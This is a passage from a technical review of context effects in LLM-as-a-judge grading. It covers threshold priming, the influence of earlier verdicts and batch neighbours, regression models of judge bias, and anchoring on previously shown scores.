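Researchers can test whether earlier items affect a grade by having a language model grade the same text twice, with different items before it each time.

### Threshold priming

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tested whether language models show threshold priming, the human tendency to score documents higher after poor ones than after good ones. Human assessors had graded passages on ten search topics, such as the life cycle of fleas, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). In each of 20 trials per topic, the experimenters picked four or eight grade 2 passages and put the same passages in two batches, after grade 3 passages in one and after grade 0 passages in the other. The model received each batch in a single prompt and scored every passage.

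The table shows how much higher the grade-2 passages scored after irrelevant passages than after excellent ones, averaged over the ten topics. Each column heading gives the number of earlier passages, then the number of grade-2 passages.

| Model | 4 + 4 | 4 + 8 | 8 + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

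Eleven of the twelve differences are positive, which is a contrast effect in the same direction as in people. GPT-4o shows the largest difference, giving the same passages an average of 2.06 after eight irrelevant ones and 1.29 after eight excellent ones. This difference of 0.77 is only about a quarter of the 3 points that a purely relative judge would produce. Such a judge would fit the whole scale to each batch, so it would give the grade-2 passages a 3 when they were the best in the batch and a 0 when they were the worst. The prompt defined each of the four grades in words, which may have limited the shift.

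With four earlier passages, the effect lasted longer in the GPT models than in the Llama models. If it had affected only the first four grade-2 passages, doubling the number of grade-2 passages would have halved the average difference. The difference fell by less than a quarter for the GPT models, so their judgements of later passages must have shifted too. It fell by more than half for Llama 2 13B and almost disappeared for Llama 2 70B.

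The reversal for Llama 2 70B in the longest batches is small and only just reached statistical significance, but individual topics showed large effects in both directions. The model scored the grade-2 passages significantly higher after excellent passages on five topics and after irrelevant ones on two. On a question about *Legionella* and pneumonia, for example, it gave 2.33 after excellent passages and 1.91 after irrelevant ones, while on a question about daily life in Thailand it gave 0.51 and 0.94. GPT-4o also reversed on one topic, Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, but only when four passages came first. With eight, it showed the usual contrast. The direction can therefore depend on the topic and the length of the batch, though the experiment did not show why.

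No trial presented the grade-2 passages alone, so it is unclear which of the two contexts moved the scores.

### Personality prompts as a remedy

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling models to imitate a person with a particular personality trait. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness to experience, to weaker cognitive biases in people. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write ten prompts, one for a high and one for a low level of each of five traits. They then repeated the threshold-priming experiment on 49 topics with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models. For each prompt, they counted how many of eight set-ups had a smaller gap between the two contexts than without a personality prompt.

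The best prompt differed between models. Instructions to be highly agreeable reduced the gap in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Instructions to be low in neuroticism had the most consistent effect, reducing the gap in six of the eight set-ups for every model. Across all ten prompts, the gap shrank in 109 of 160 cases for the Llama models but in only 27 of 80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

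These counts are weak evidence for a remedy. All ten prompts shared one baseline, so an unusually large gap in the baseline would make most of them seem to help. The counts also do not measure how much the gap shrank. A prompt that made a model give every passage the same score would close the gap but make the scores useless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine accuracy.

### Conversations full of earlier verdicts

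In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) studied yes-or-no verdicts in long conversations. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering whether a piece of code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate for a forum, or a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. These earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit had chosen them himself, and they were correct, so the models saw bad code rejected and good code approved. He repeated every condition ten times, which took 84,088 calls.

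Temkit then compared the majority verdict in each cell (one model, one item, and one type and length of history) with the majority verdict in a fresh context. The two differed in 15.3% of cells overall, with rates of 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains little of this, because about 97% of the repeated verdicts in a fresh context agreed with the majority.

The direction of the shift is harder to establish, because Temkit's text and his formula contradict each other. He writes that history pushes models towards "no". His formula takes the probability of "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history and subtracts the probability of "no" in a fresh context. For a mostly positive history, it does the same with "yes". The average results were −0.113 after mostly negative histories, −0.101 after balanced ones and +0.053 after mostly positive ones. By the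 formula, then, "yes" became more likely after all three kinds of history.

The other data support the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten fresh-context trials and accepted them in all ten trials after a mostly negative history. When Temkit looked at token probabilities for the code items, the average probability of "Yes" in a fresh context was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose after both mostly positive and mostly negative histories. From these starting values, the probability of "No" could rise by only about 14 points on average. In another experiment with the same models and items, the average shift after negative histories was 36 to 39 points, so the models must have moved towards "Yes".

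In AMEL, models approved more items even after a run of rejections, so they were not simply repeating the prevailing verdict. The rise in "yes" answers was about 6 points larger after mostly negative histories than after mostly positive ones, which suggests a weak contrast effect on top of a general shift towards "yes". This comparison is less certain, because Temkit warns that the averages for the different histories were not based on exactly the same mix of items.

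The mixed signs also affect the main result, a Cohen's d of −0.17 with a confidence interval from −0.21 to −0.13. A rise in "yes" counts as negative for two kinds of history and as positive for the third, so the shifts partly cancel out. The overall average is 5.4 points, but it would be about 9 if every shift towards "yes" had the same sign. Temkit's program also could not classify 7% of the answers as "yes" or "no". Under extreme assumptions about these answers, d could be anywhere between −0.03 and −0.32.

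Some of the changed verdicts may be improvements. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B rejected most of the code, although about a third of it was meant to be clearly good. A history of correct verdicts may have shown them what counted as acceptable. In line with this, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B when Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers. The models may also have become more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. Temkit reversed the question to "Should this code be rejected?", but he compared only the sizes of the shifts, so the test does not show whether this happened.

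Verdicts shifted more on difficult items, with difficulty measured in Temkit by how much the ten fresh-context verdicts disagreed. The effect size d was −0.36 for the most uncertain items and −0.15 for items that always received the same verdict. The gap was wider in percentage points, at 13.5 against 4.1. The absolute size of the shift also correlated with uncertainty (rank correlation 0.47).

Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit did not test histories of one to four items, so one item might be enough to produce the full effect. The effect may not level off after five items in every model, because the probability of "Yes" in Llama 3.2 3B kept rising between five and fifty items, by 4 points after negative histories and 13 after positive ones.

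Temkit also placed five rejections at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 items in which the other 45 verdicts were balanced. The shift was almost the same in each case (36, 39 and 38 points), and he concluded that five biased verdicts are enough to cause it, wherever they appear. But fully balanced conversations of 50 items had shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same kind of code. The five rejections may therefore have added nothing, which would explain why their position made little difference.

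### Other answers to the same question

A judge may also see other answers to the question it is grading, for example when several models discuss a problem before one of them gives a final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer factual questions from three benchmarks. The models then read claims from six named people and answered again. The six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judge models rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the claims visible and once without.

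The same answer had to be rated twice because the claims also changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that an answer supported the chosen wrong claim rose from 14% without claims to 33% after six wrong ones. Comparing ratings between groups would have mixed this change with the judge's reaction to the claims.

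Guerra and colleagues summarized each judge's reaction in one coefficient. It is positive if correct claims raise the judge's ratings and wrong claims lower them, and negative if the reverse happens.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

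The coefficients are in log-odds. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, six correct claims multiply the odds of a rating above any given level by 1.9, and six wrong claims divide them by 1.9. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which rated only the TruthfulQA answers, had negative coefficients. Removing judges' ratings of answers from their own model family did not change the sign of any coefficient in the table.

A negative coefficient can have two explanations. If six wrong claims raise an answer's rating, the judge may have conformed, accepting the claims and rewarding an answer that repeats them, or the answer may have benefited from contrast with six bad ones. Guerra and colleagues point out that the coefficient cannot separate these explanations because it does not account for whether the answer agreed with the claims. Their statistical model also assumes that evenly split claims have no effect and that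 correct and wrong claims have equal and opposite effects, so it would not detect a judge that became harsher whenever it saw other answers.

As with AMEL, a change of rating is not always a mistake, because correct claims give the judge useful information. In a separate check, Guerra and colleagues asked the four judges in the table to rate known correct and known wrong answers. Correct answers scored an average of 1.59 points higher than wrong ones without the official answer in the prompt, and 3.30 points higher with it. Seeing the official answer helped the judges separate correct answers from wrong ones, but in the main experiment the judges were not told whether the six people were right.

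### Random neighbours

The experiments so far used deliberately one-sided contexts, but an ordinary batch usually mixes good and bad items. Xie and Alanwar therefore had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade each of 2,000 items per task in several random batches of 25. The models judged how harmful social-media comments were, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a reviewer had given.

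Moving the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and short answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. In one example, a model marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. The verdicts on short answers changed even though the prompt specified that each answer "is graded on its own". Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. For star ratings, an easier task, the five smaller models changed only 3% to 4%.

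Xie and Alanwar also separated the influence of the neighbouring texts from that of the model's earlier verdicts. They stopped a model just before it wrote a verdict, replaced part of what it had already read or written, and checked whether the next verdict changed. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level, except those already at the bottom, changed 8% to 54%, depending on the model and task. These percentages include changes in both directions, so they don't distinguish assimilation from contrast.

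An overall score can hide such changes. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared batches with single-item prompts for choosing which studies to include in a literature review. In one review, batching raised the F2 score, which rewards finding relevant studies more than it penalizes including irrelevant ones, from 0.37 to 0.46. But the judge also misclassified 85 studies that it had classified correctly one at a time, and corrected only 29 of its single-item errors.

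### How the designs differ

| Experiment | Earlier verdicts in view | Were they correct? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* | The model's own scores | Not controlled | One prompt |
| Temkit | Verdicts chosen by the experimenter | Yes | 5 to 50 turns |
| Guerra and colleagues | No scores, but six people's claims | All, half or none | One prompt |
| Xie and Alanwar | The model's own verdicts, sometimes edited | Not controlled | One prompt |

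The first design measures a net effect, because a model that has just given several passages a 3 has both those passages and its own high scores in its context. If it tended to repeat its scores, the next passage would score higher, just as people's answers shift towards their previous answer. The scores were usually lower, so any such tendency must have been weaker than the contrast with the passages. In Llama 2 70B the two effects may have been closer to balance, which would explain why the direction of the net effect varied between topics, but nobody has tested this.

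How to interpret a shift depends on whether the earlier verdicts are correct. A judge can learn the intended standard from correct verdicts, as may have happened in Temkit's experiment. When the earlier verdicts are a model's own, its mistakes can carry over into later ones. *Batch Prompting* (2023), an early study of batching to save money, found that accuracy fell as batches grew and suggested that errors on early items might spread to later ones.

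Temkit also tried conversations in which three models gave all the verdicts themselves. When clearly good items came first and clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Accurate judges would also answer "no" more often as the items got worse, so the result does not show that earlier verdicts caused the rise. When he alternated items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no", the answers did not drift significantly.

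Later items in a single prompt can affect the verdicts on earlier ones, which cannot happen in a conversation that presents one item at a time. Even so, the verdict on the first item in a batch is the most stable. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and reordered the others, 4% of verdicts changed in the first position and 10% to 12% in the other positions they tested. The first verdict is the only one the model writes without seeing any of its earlier verdicts.

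### What a fresh context removes and what it costs

Grading each item in a fresh context removes the neighbouring items, their order, the earlier verdicts and the item's position in the batch. Temkit recommends it for important decisions, and Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items. A fresh context does not correct a judge that is generally too harsh or that misreads the rubric.

Cheaper remedies leave much of the effect in place. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions about harm and short answers differed from those made in a fresh context, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items. Xie and Alanwar also graded each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, which cost nine times as much and left 52% to 60% of the changes between batches. Taking the majority over fifteen random batches did little to restore the fresh-context verdicts. The majority differed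 from them on 8% to 18% of items, compared with 11% to 20% for a single batch.

The main cost of a fresh context is that the model has to process the instructions again for every item. Providers can reduce this cost by storing, or caching, text that many prompts share. Suppose the instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, each batch has k items, and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price. Leaving aside the model's output and the cost of first storing the instructions, the input cost per item, in full-price tokens, is:

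fresh context, cached instructions = cS + L

batch, uncached instructions = S/k + L

If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 200, a batch holds 25 items and cached text is discounted by 90%, judging each item in a fresh context costs as much as 300 full-price tokens with the instructions cached and 1,200 without caching. Judging in batches costs 240 per item without caching and 204 with the instructions cached. The discount requires the instructions to come before the item, and some providers cache only text above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

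Grading each item in a fresh context also prevents useful comparisons between items. *BatchEval* (2024) uses the other items in a batch as reference points and regroups the items over several rounds to reduce the effect of any one batch. Its scores agreed better with human ratings than scores given to items one at a time, and at a lower cost. Xie and Alanwar's four larger models also separated harmful from harmless comments somewhat better in batches, because they gave many comments the same level when grading each one separately.

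A verdict in a fresh context is therefore more independent, but it isn't always more accurate. Xie and Alanwar compared the fresh-context verdict on each item with the majority verdict from fifteen batches. Where the two disagreed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task.

Temkit suggests that evaluators who cannot use a fresh context for every item could reserve it for uncertain ones. Context affects these items more, but Xie and Alanwar found that new batches also changed 6% to 21% of the decisions that models had made confidently in a fresh context when judging harm and short answers. Both studies measured uncertainty by first grading each item alone, so identifying uncertain items this way would require the calls that the evaluator wanted to avoid.

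## Statistical models of judges grading shuffled batches

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, recorded language models' verdicts trial by trial, as psychologists do with listeners' answers to tones. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) each read 30 research proposals in a single context and accepted or rejected them one by one. They did this for 200 random orders, the same for every judge, which gave 6,000 verdicts per judge.

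### Why the raw acceptance rates mislead

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals immediately after a rejection and 66.6% immediately after an acceptance. The gap is 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9), and the other two judges showed similar patterns. This looks like contrast with the previous verdict, whereas people judging tones usually shift towards their previous answer. People making yes-or-no decisions may behave more like Gemini. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue on asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires as evidence that people avoid streaks of the same decision.

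Part of Gemini's gap would appear even if it judged every proposal independently. Each proposal occurs only once per batch, so one that was just accepted cannot come next. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 21 of 30 proposals, or 70%, which is close to Gemini's overall acceptance rate of 68.6%. After accepting one proposal, it would accept 20 of the other 29, or 69.0%. After rejecting one, it would accept 21 of the other 29, or 72.4%. The gap is 3.4 points, although context has no effect on this judge.

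That is the most this artefact can contribute with 30 items. If a judge's verdict on the same proposal varies from batch to batch, this maximum is multiplied by the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between proposals. If that share were one half, the artefact would be 1.7 points.

Variation in strictness between batches has the opposite effect. Acceptances often follow one another in a lenient batch because they are common there, and the same is true of rejections in a strict batch. The variation in Gemini's strictness that Li and Ding estimated would make acceptance about 8 points more likely after an acceptance than after a rejection if all the proposals were equally good, and the difference would be smaller if they varied in quality. The raw gap is therefore biased in both directions as a measure of the previous verdict's effect.

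### A model with separate terms for each influence

Li and Ding separated these influences with a regression model:

log-odds of acceptance = Q + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + b₃Y₃ + gF + U

Q is the quality of the proposal as this judge sees it. Y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and Y₂ and Y₃ do the same for the proposals two and three places back. F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest. U is the leniency of the batch, which varies randomly around zero. The coefficient b measures the effect of earlier verdicts, and g measures the effect of coming first in a batch. Because Q is specific to each proposal, the model in effect compares verdicts on the same proposal after an acceptance and after a rejection, which removes the artefact.

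Li and Ding chose the number of earlier verdicts separately for each judge, using standard criteria for comparing models. The last column of the table converts the batch variance into percentages. For a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch, it gives the chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter or more lenient.

| Judge | Proposals accepted | Earlier verdicts in the model | Variance of U | Strict and lenient batch |
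|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 1 | 0.446 | 34%, 66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 3 | 1.173 | 25%, 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 3 | 0.418 | 34%, 66% |

Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so differences in strictness must come from their order or from chance in the model's output.

For all three judges, accepting a proposal lowered the chance of accepting the next one in the batch. Gemini's coefficient was −0.529, so a proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 61% chance after an acceptance. This 12-point drop is larger than the raw gap because variation in strictness hides part of the effect, and because the chances of proposals that Gemini almost always accepts or rejects can hardly change. Claude's coefficient was −1.055, which would lower the same proposal's chance from 73% to 48%.

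Claude's verdicts also moved away from the verdicts two and three places back, with coefficients of −0.380 and −0.311. GPT-5.4-mini showed a clear effect of the last verdict and of the one three places back. People judging tones show a similar contrast with older tones.

Being first in a batch lowered Gemini's log-odds of acceptance by 0.528 and raised Claude's by 1.879, which multiplies the odds by 6.5. Li and Ding used Claude's coefficients to calculate the chances of acceptance for six equally good proposals. Of the earlier verdicts, they included only the effect of the most recent one. The first proposal would have a 91% chance of acceptance and the second only 42%, because it would usually follow an acceptance. The third would have a 54% chance, and the rest about 51%.

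The coefficients can't show whether a judge reacts to its previous verdict or to the proposal it was judging. Accepted proposals are usually better than rejected ones, and the equation has no term for the previous proposal's quality, so contrast with a strong proposal would look like an effect of its acceptance. Xie and Alanwar's edits to verdicts and texts suggest that both matter, at least in other models and tasks.

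### Predicting new batches

To test the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new shuffled batches of the same proposals. They kept the coefficients from the first 200 batches, simulated the new batches 500 times and recorded how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection followed by an acceptance, occurred one, two and three places apart. This gave 12 frequencies per judge. The real frequency lay within the 95% prediction interval in 34 of 36 cases. In the other two, GPT-5.4-mini accepted a proposal two or three places after a rejection slightly more often than predicted.

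The intervals were between 1.3 and 5.5 percentage points wide, too narrow for the model to succeed by making vague predictions. Gemini's model passed all 12 checks, including those for verdicts two and three places apart, although the only earlier verdict it includes is the one immediately before.

However, the 36 checks overlap heavily. The four frequencies at each distance must add up to 100%, and in a long series, changes from rejection to acceptance occur about as often as the reverse. All of a judge's frequencies also depend on its overall acceptance rate. The test therefore supports the model as a description of how these judges treat these 30 proposals, but less strongly than 36 independent successes would. It does not show that the coefficients apply to other material.

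### Finding the best item

Many evaluators shuffle the items in each batch and average the verdicts on each item. Li and Ding proved that, in a version of their model with only one earlier verdict, this method finds the best item if there are enough batches and the best item is far enough ahead. Over many random orders, every item appears in each position and follows every other item equally often, so context shifts all the averages by similar amounts and a better item still gets a higher average.

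The contexts differ slightly between items because an item can never follow itself. Other items sometimes come straight after the best item, which puts them at a disadvantage that the best item never faces. The proof therefore requires a minimum gap between the acceptance rates of the best two items. With Gemini's coefficient, this minimum is about 2.3 percentage points for 30 items and about 12 points for six items. It is based on the worst case, so averaging may also work when the gap is smaller.

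With few batches, an item may by chance appear first or follow strong items unusually often. A Williams square, a design E. J. Williams published in 1949, prevents this. The square below arranges four items in four batches.

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each item appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other item exactly once. Such a square exists for any even number of items, and a complete one needs as many batches as items. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applied the same principle to the order of calls to a judge, after an initial study with a fixed schedule could not rule out drift and carry-over as explanations of its results.

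A Williams square reduces the random variation that comes from order without changing an item's expected average. Li and Ding simulated six items, one of them slightly better than the rest. With a simulated judge based on Claude, the square raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 percentage points with six batches, 2.0 with 12 and 3.1 with 18 (from 48.1% to 51.2%). A judge based on Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly depends on position, showed no detectable gain. In the simulation based on Claude, fitting the regression model to ordinary shuffled batches worked about as well as the square, and combining the two added little. The benefit shrinks as the number of items grows, because most of the unevenness is in the first position.

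These results apply to batches that contain every item. If the pool is too large for that, the evaluator must divide it, and reshuffling each batch leaves the same items together. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment with nine orders per batch, 11% to 22% of the variation between random batches, measured on the underlying scale of their statistical model, came from which items shared the prompt. Even a small share of the variance can change many decisions, because the number of changed decisions falls only with the square root of the variance. Removing 83% of a small variance would still leave about 41% of the changes. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with an unlimited number of orders, two batches would give different majority verdicts on 4.5% to 8.9% of items. Distributing the items over new random batches averages out the influence of the other items in the prompt as well as the influence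 of order.

### Comparing two groups

Averaging is riskier when an evaluator compares two groups of items, such as answers from two systems. Suppose the first group has two items of quality 1 and the second has items of quality −1 and 3, so the mean quality is 1 in both. If nothing else affects the verdicts, the judge accepts each item in the first group 73% of the time. In the second, it accepts one item 27% of the time and the other 95%, an average of 61%.

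The groups differ because equal changes in log-odds don't produce equal changes in percentage. Raising the log-odds from 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points, while lowering them from 1 to −1 subtracts 46. More batches make the averages of 73% and 61% more precise without bringing them closer together, so a statistical test gives increasingly strong evidence that the first group is better.

This is an error if the goal is to compare mean quality in log-odds, as Li and Ding want to do. But a funder who wants to know which group contains more proposals that the judge would accept should compare the percentages. The example contains no context effect, so the problem is unrelated to the order of items, and a fresh context would not remove it.

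Context can nevertheless reverse the comparison. If the judge becomes stricter and lowers the log-odds of every item by 2, the first group's log-odds become −1 and −1 and the second group's become −3 and 1. The average acceptance rates are now 27% and 39%, so the second group is ahead even though the difference in mean quality is still zero. A similar problem arises with rating scales. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards can reverse real differences when they treat the steps between scores as equal, and that collecting more data doesn't correct this.

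Li and Ding simulated the comparison with two groups of 15 items that had the same mean quality, −0.5, but different spreads (standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11). Because the mean was below zero, averaging favoured the more varied group. It ranked that group higher in 83.1% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98.1% with 150. An unbiased method would do so about half the time. A test that should give 5% false positives gave 18.1% with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A Williams square did not help, because it reduces random variation but does not remove this bias.

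The regression model kept false positives between 3.8% and 5.5% with a standard test. With a second test, which resampled whole batches, the rate was 18.2% for 30 batches and between 6.0% and 8.2% for larger numbers of batches. These results favour the model partly because the simulated verdicts came from the same kind of model. In a harder simulation, the judge reacted to its last three verdicts while the fitted model allowed for only one. The false positive rate was 24.5% with 30 batches and fell to 5.5% with 150.

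When the groups differed in quality but had equal spreads, averaging detected the difference as often as the model did. Averaging is therefore riskiest when one group varies much more than the other, as when one system gives uniformly fair answers and another alternates between excellent and poor ones.

### A comparison of two statistical methods

Li and Ding also tried both approaches on real verdicts. Two statistical methods, the graphical lasso and GNC-lasso, had each selected 25 pairs of related terms from a collection of statistics papers. GNC-lasso also uses coauthorship data. Ten pairs appeared in both lists, leaving 15 unique to each method. In 160 shuffled batches, the three judges decided whether each of these 30 pairs was a meaningful association. A positive number in the table favours GNC-lasso.

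| Judge | Difference in acceptance rate | Difference in mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | +2.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | −0.18 (not significant) |

Li and Ding treat GNC-lasso as the right answer because human evaluation in an earlier paper favoured it. Averaging was right for one judge, inconclusive for another and wrong for the third, while the regression model was right for two judges and inconclusive for the other. For GPT-5.4-mini, the regression model needed about half as many batches as averaging to reach the same confidence.

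The example shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the model's conclusion is better. The reference answer comes from the paper by Li et al. that introduced GNC-lasso. The tests also measure only how much the result would vary in new batches of the same 30 pairs, so Claude's p-value of about 2 in a trillion doesn't mean that GNC-lasso would win with other pairs.

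Mean log-odds also give great weight to pairs on which a judge's verdicts are almost unanimous. The difference between acceptance rates of 99% and 99.9% counts as much as the difference between 50% and 91%, although the first is hard to measure with 160 verdicts per pair. If a judge accepts a pair every time, the data place no upper limit on the pair's log-odds. Li and Ding therefore added a mild prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely, so the estimates for such pairs depend partly on that assumption. Gemini's verdicts were unanimous on 60% of the pairs, and it accepted 86% of all pairs, which left little information for either method.

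### Regression models of other judge biases

Other researchers use regression to measure biases unrelated to batches. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a Bayesian framework that gives a range of plausible values for each bias. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) explain the same kind of framework in detail in *Skewed Score*.

In the simplest case, a person and an LLM judge score the same answers from two systems on a ten-point scale. The regression jointly estimates how much harsher the judge is than the person and which system is better. It treats each score as an interval on a continuous scale and estimates the intervals' boundaries, so the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. Further terms can show whether a judge favours its own model family or longer answers, and whether two graders disagree more on some questions than on others.

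The framework can also separate consistent harshness from random disagreement. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, a standard measure of agreement between graders is below zero, which suggests that they hardly agree. Agreement rises substantially once the regression removes each grader's harshness or leniency, so most of the disagreement was a consistent difference in level. To show that a bias is negligible, Dubois and colleagues suggest that the evaluator decide which effects are too small to matter, for example those between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds, and then check whether the whole range of plausible values for the bias lies within those limits. An effect of 0.18 would change a 50% chance to about 54%.

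All these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how large the biases of real judges are. None of the worked models has a term for earlier verdicts, position in a batch or differences between batches. Without such terms, a context effect can distort the estimates of other effects. If a judge always reads system A's answers straight after stronger answers from system B, contrast lowers A's scores and the regression underestimates A's quality. Random order prevents this systematic error, but context effects still add variation to the scores.

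Researchers who study exam marking have a similar tool, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to LLM evaluation. For essays, its usual form is:

log-odds of a score over the one below = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The many-facet Rasch model puts essays, questions and markers on one scale, so it can correct an essay's result for a harsh marker. Its severity term is the marker's general harshness, and its threshold term allows some steps on the rating scale to be harder to reach than others. But the usual versions give each marker a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the assumption that severity and consistency do not depend on the order of marking. Xie and Alanwar likewise note that existing measurement frameworks for LLM judges leave out the composition of the batch.

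Li and Ding's model includes terms for order and batch but handles only yes-or-no verdicts. They suggest extending it to scores with an ordered scale like the one Dubois and colleagues use, but they would need to rework their proofs about averaging and Williams squares.

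## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score

Showing a judge an earlier score without the item it was given to can reveal the effect of the number alone. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, a shift of an estimate towards a number that people have just seen. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

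Researchers often measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, this index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, give a typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 for people.

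Unlike a standard, the number on the wheel is not the score of any item, so people have no item to compare with what they are judging. A scored example in a judge's prompt, as in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), provides one.

### Old scores attached to a text

An LLM judge can see a bare score when a system has a rejected text revised and resubmits it with the old score attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. The study used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer of moderate to good quality for each task, and these answers stayed the same throughout.

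Eight judges scored the texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. Another also described the answer as a revision. The full metadata prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which was a random number between 0 and 3.99. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the number was random. Each judge scored each text 100 times with each prompt at four temperatures, which took 192,000 calls and produced 185,271 valid scores.

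The table compares the full metadata prompt with the prompt without metadata. The confidence intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
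| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. The increases in pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance. The effect did not consistently shrink with model size, since it was smallest for the middle-sized Llama model.

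Cohen's d ranks the judges differently. It is −0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B but −0.44 for Claude, because Claude's scores were roughly four times as spread out. The effect on the pass rate depends on how many scores lie near 4. Gemma's mean fell much less than Llama 3.2 3B's, but its pass rate fell more.

The fall also varied by type of task, averaging only 0.05 for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types. In the 60 combinations of judge and task with a mean between 3 and 4.5 without metadata, scores fell by 0.23 on average, and 50 of the 60 means went down. The downward shift therefore doesn't seem to come only from texts that already score close to 5, which have more room to fall than to rise.

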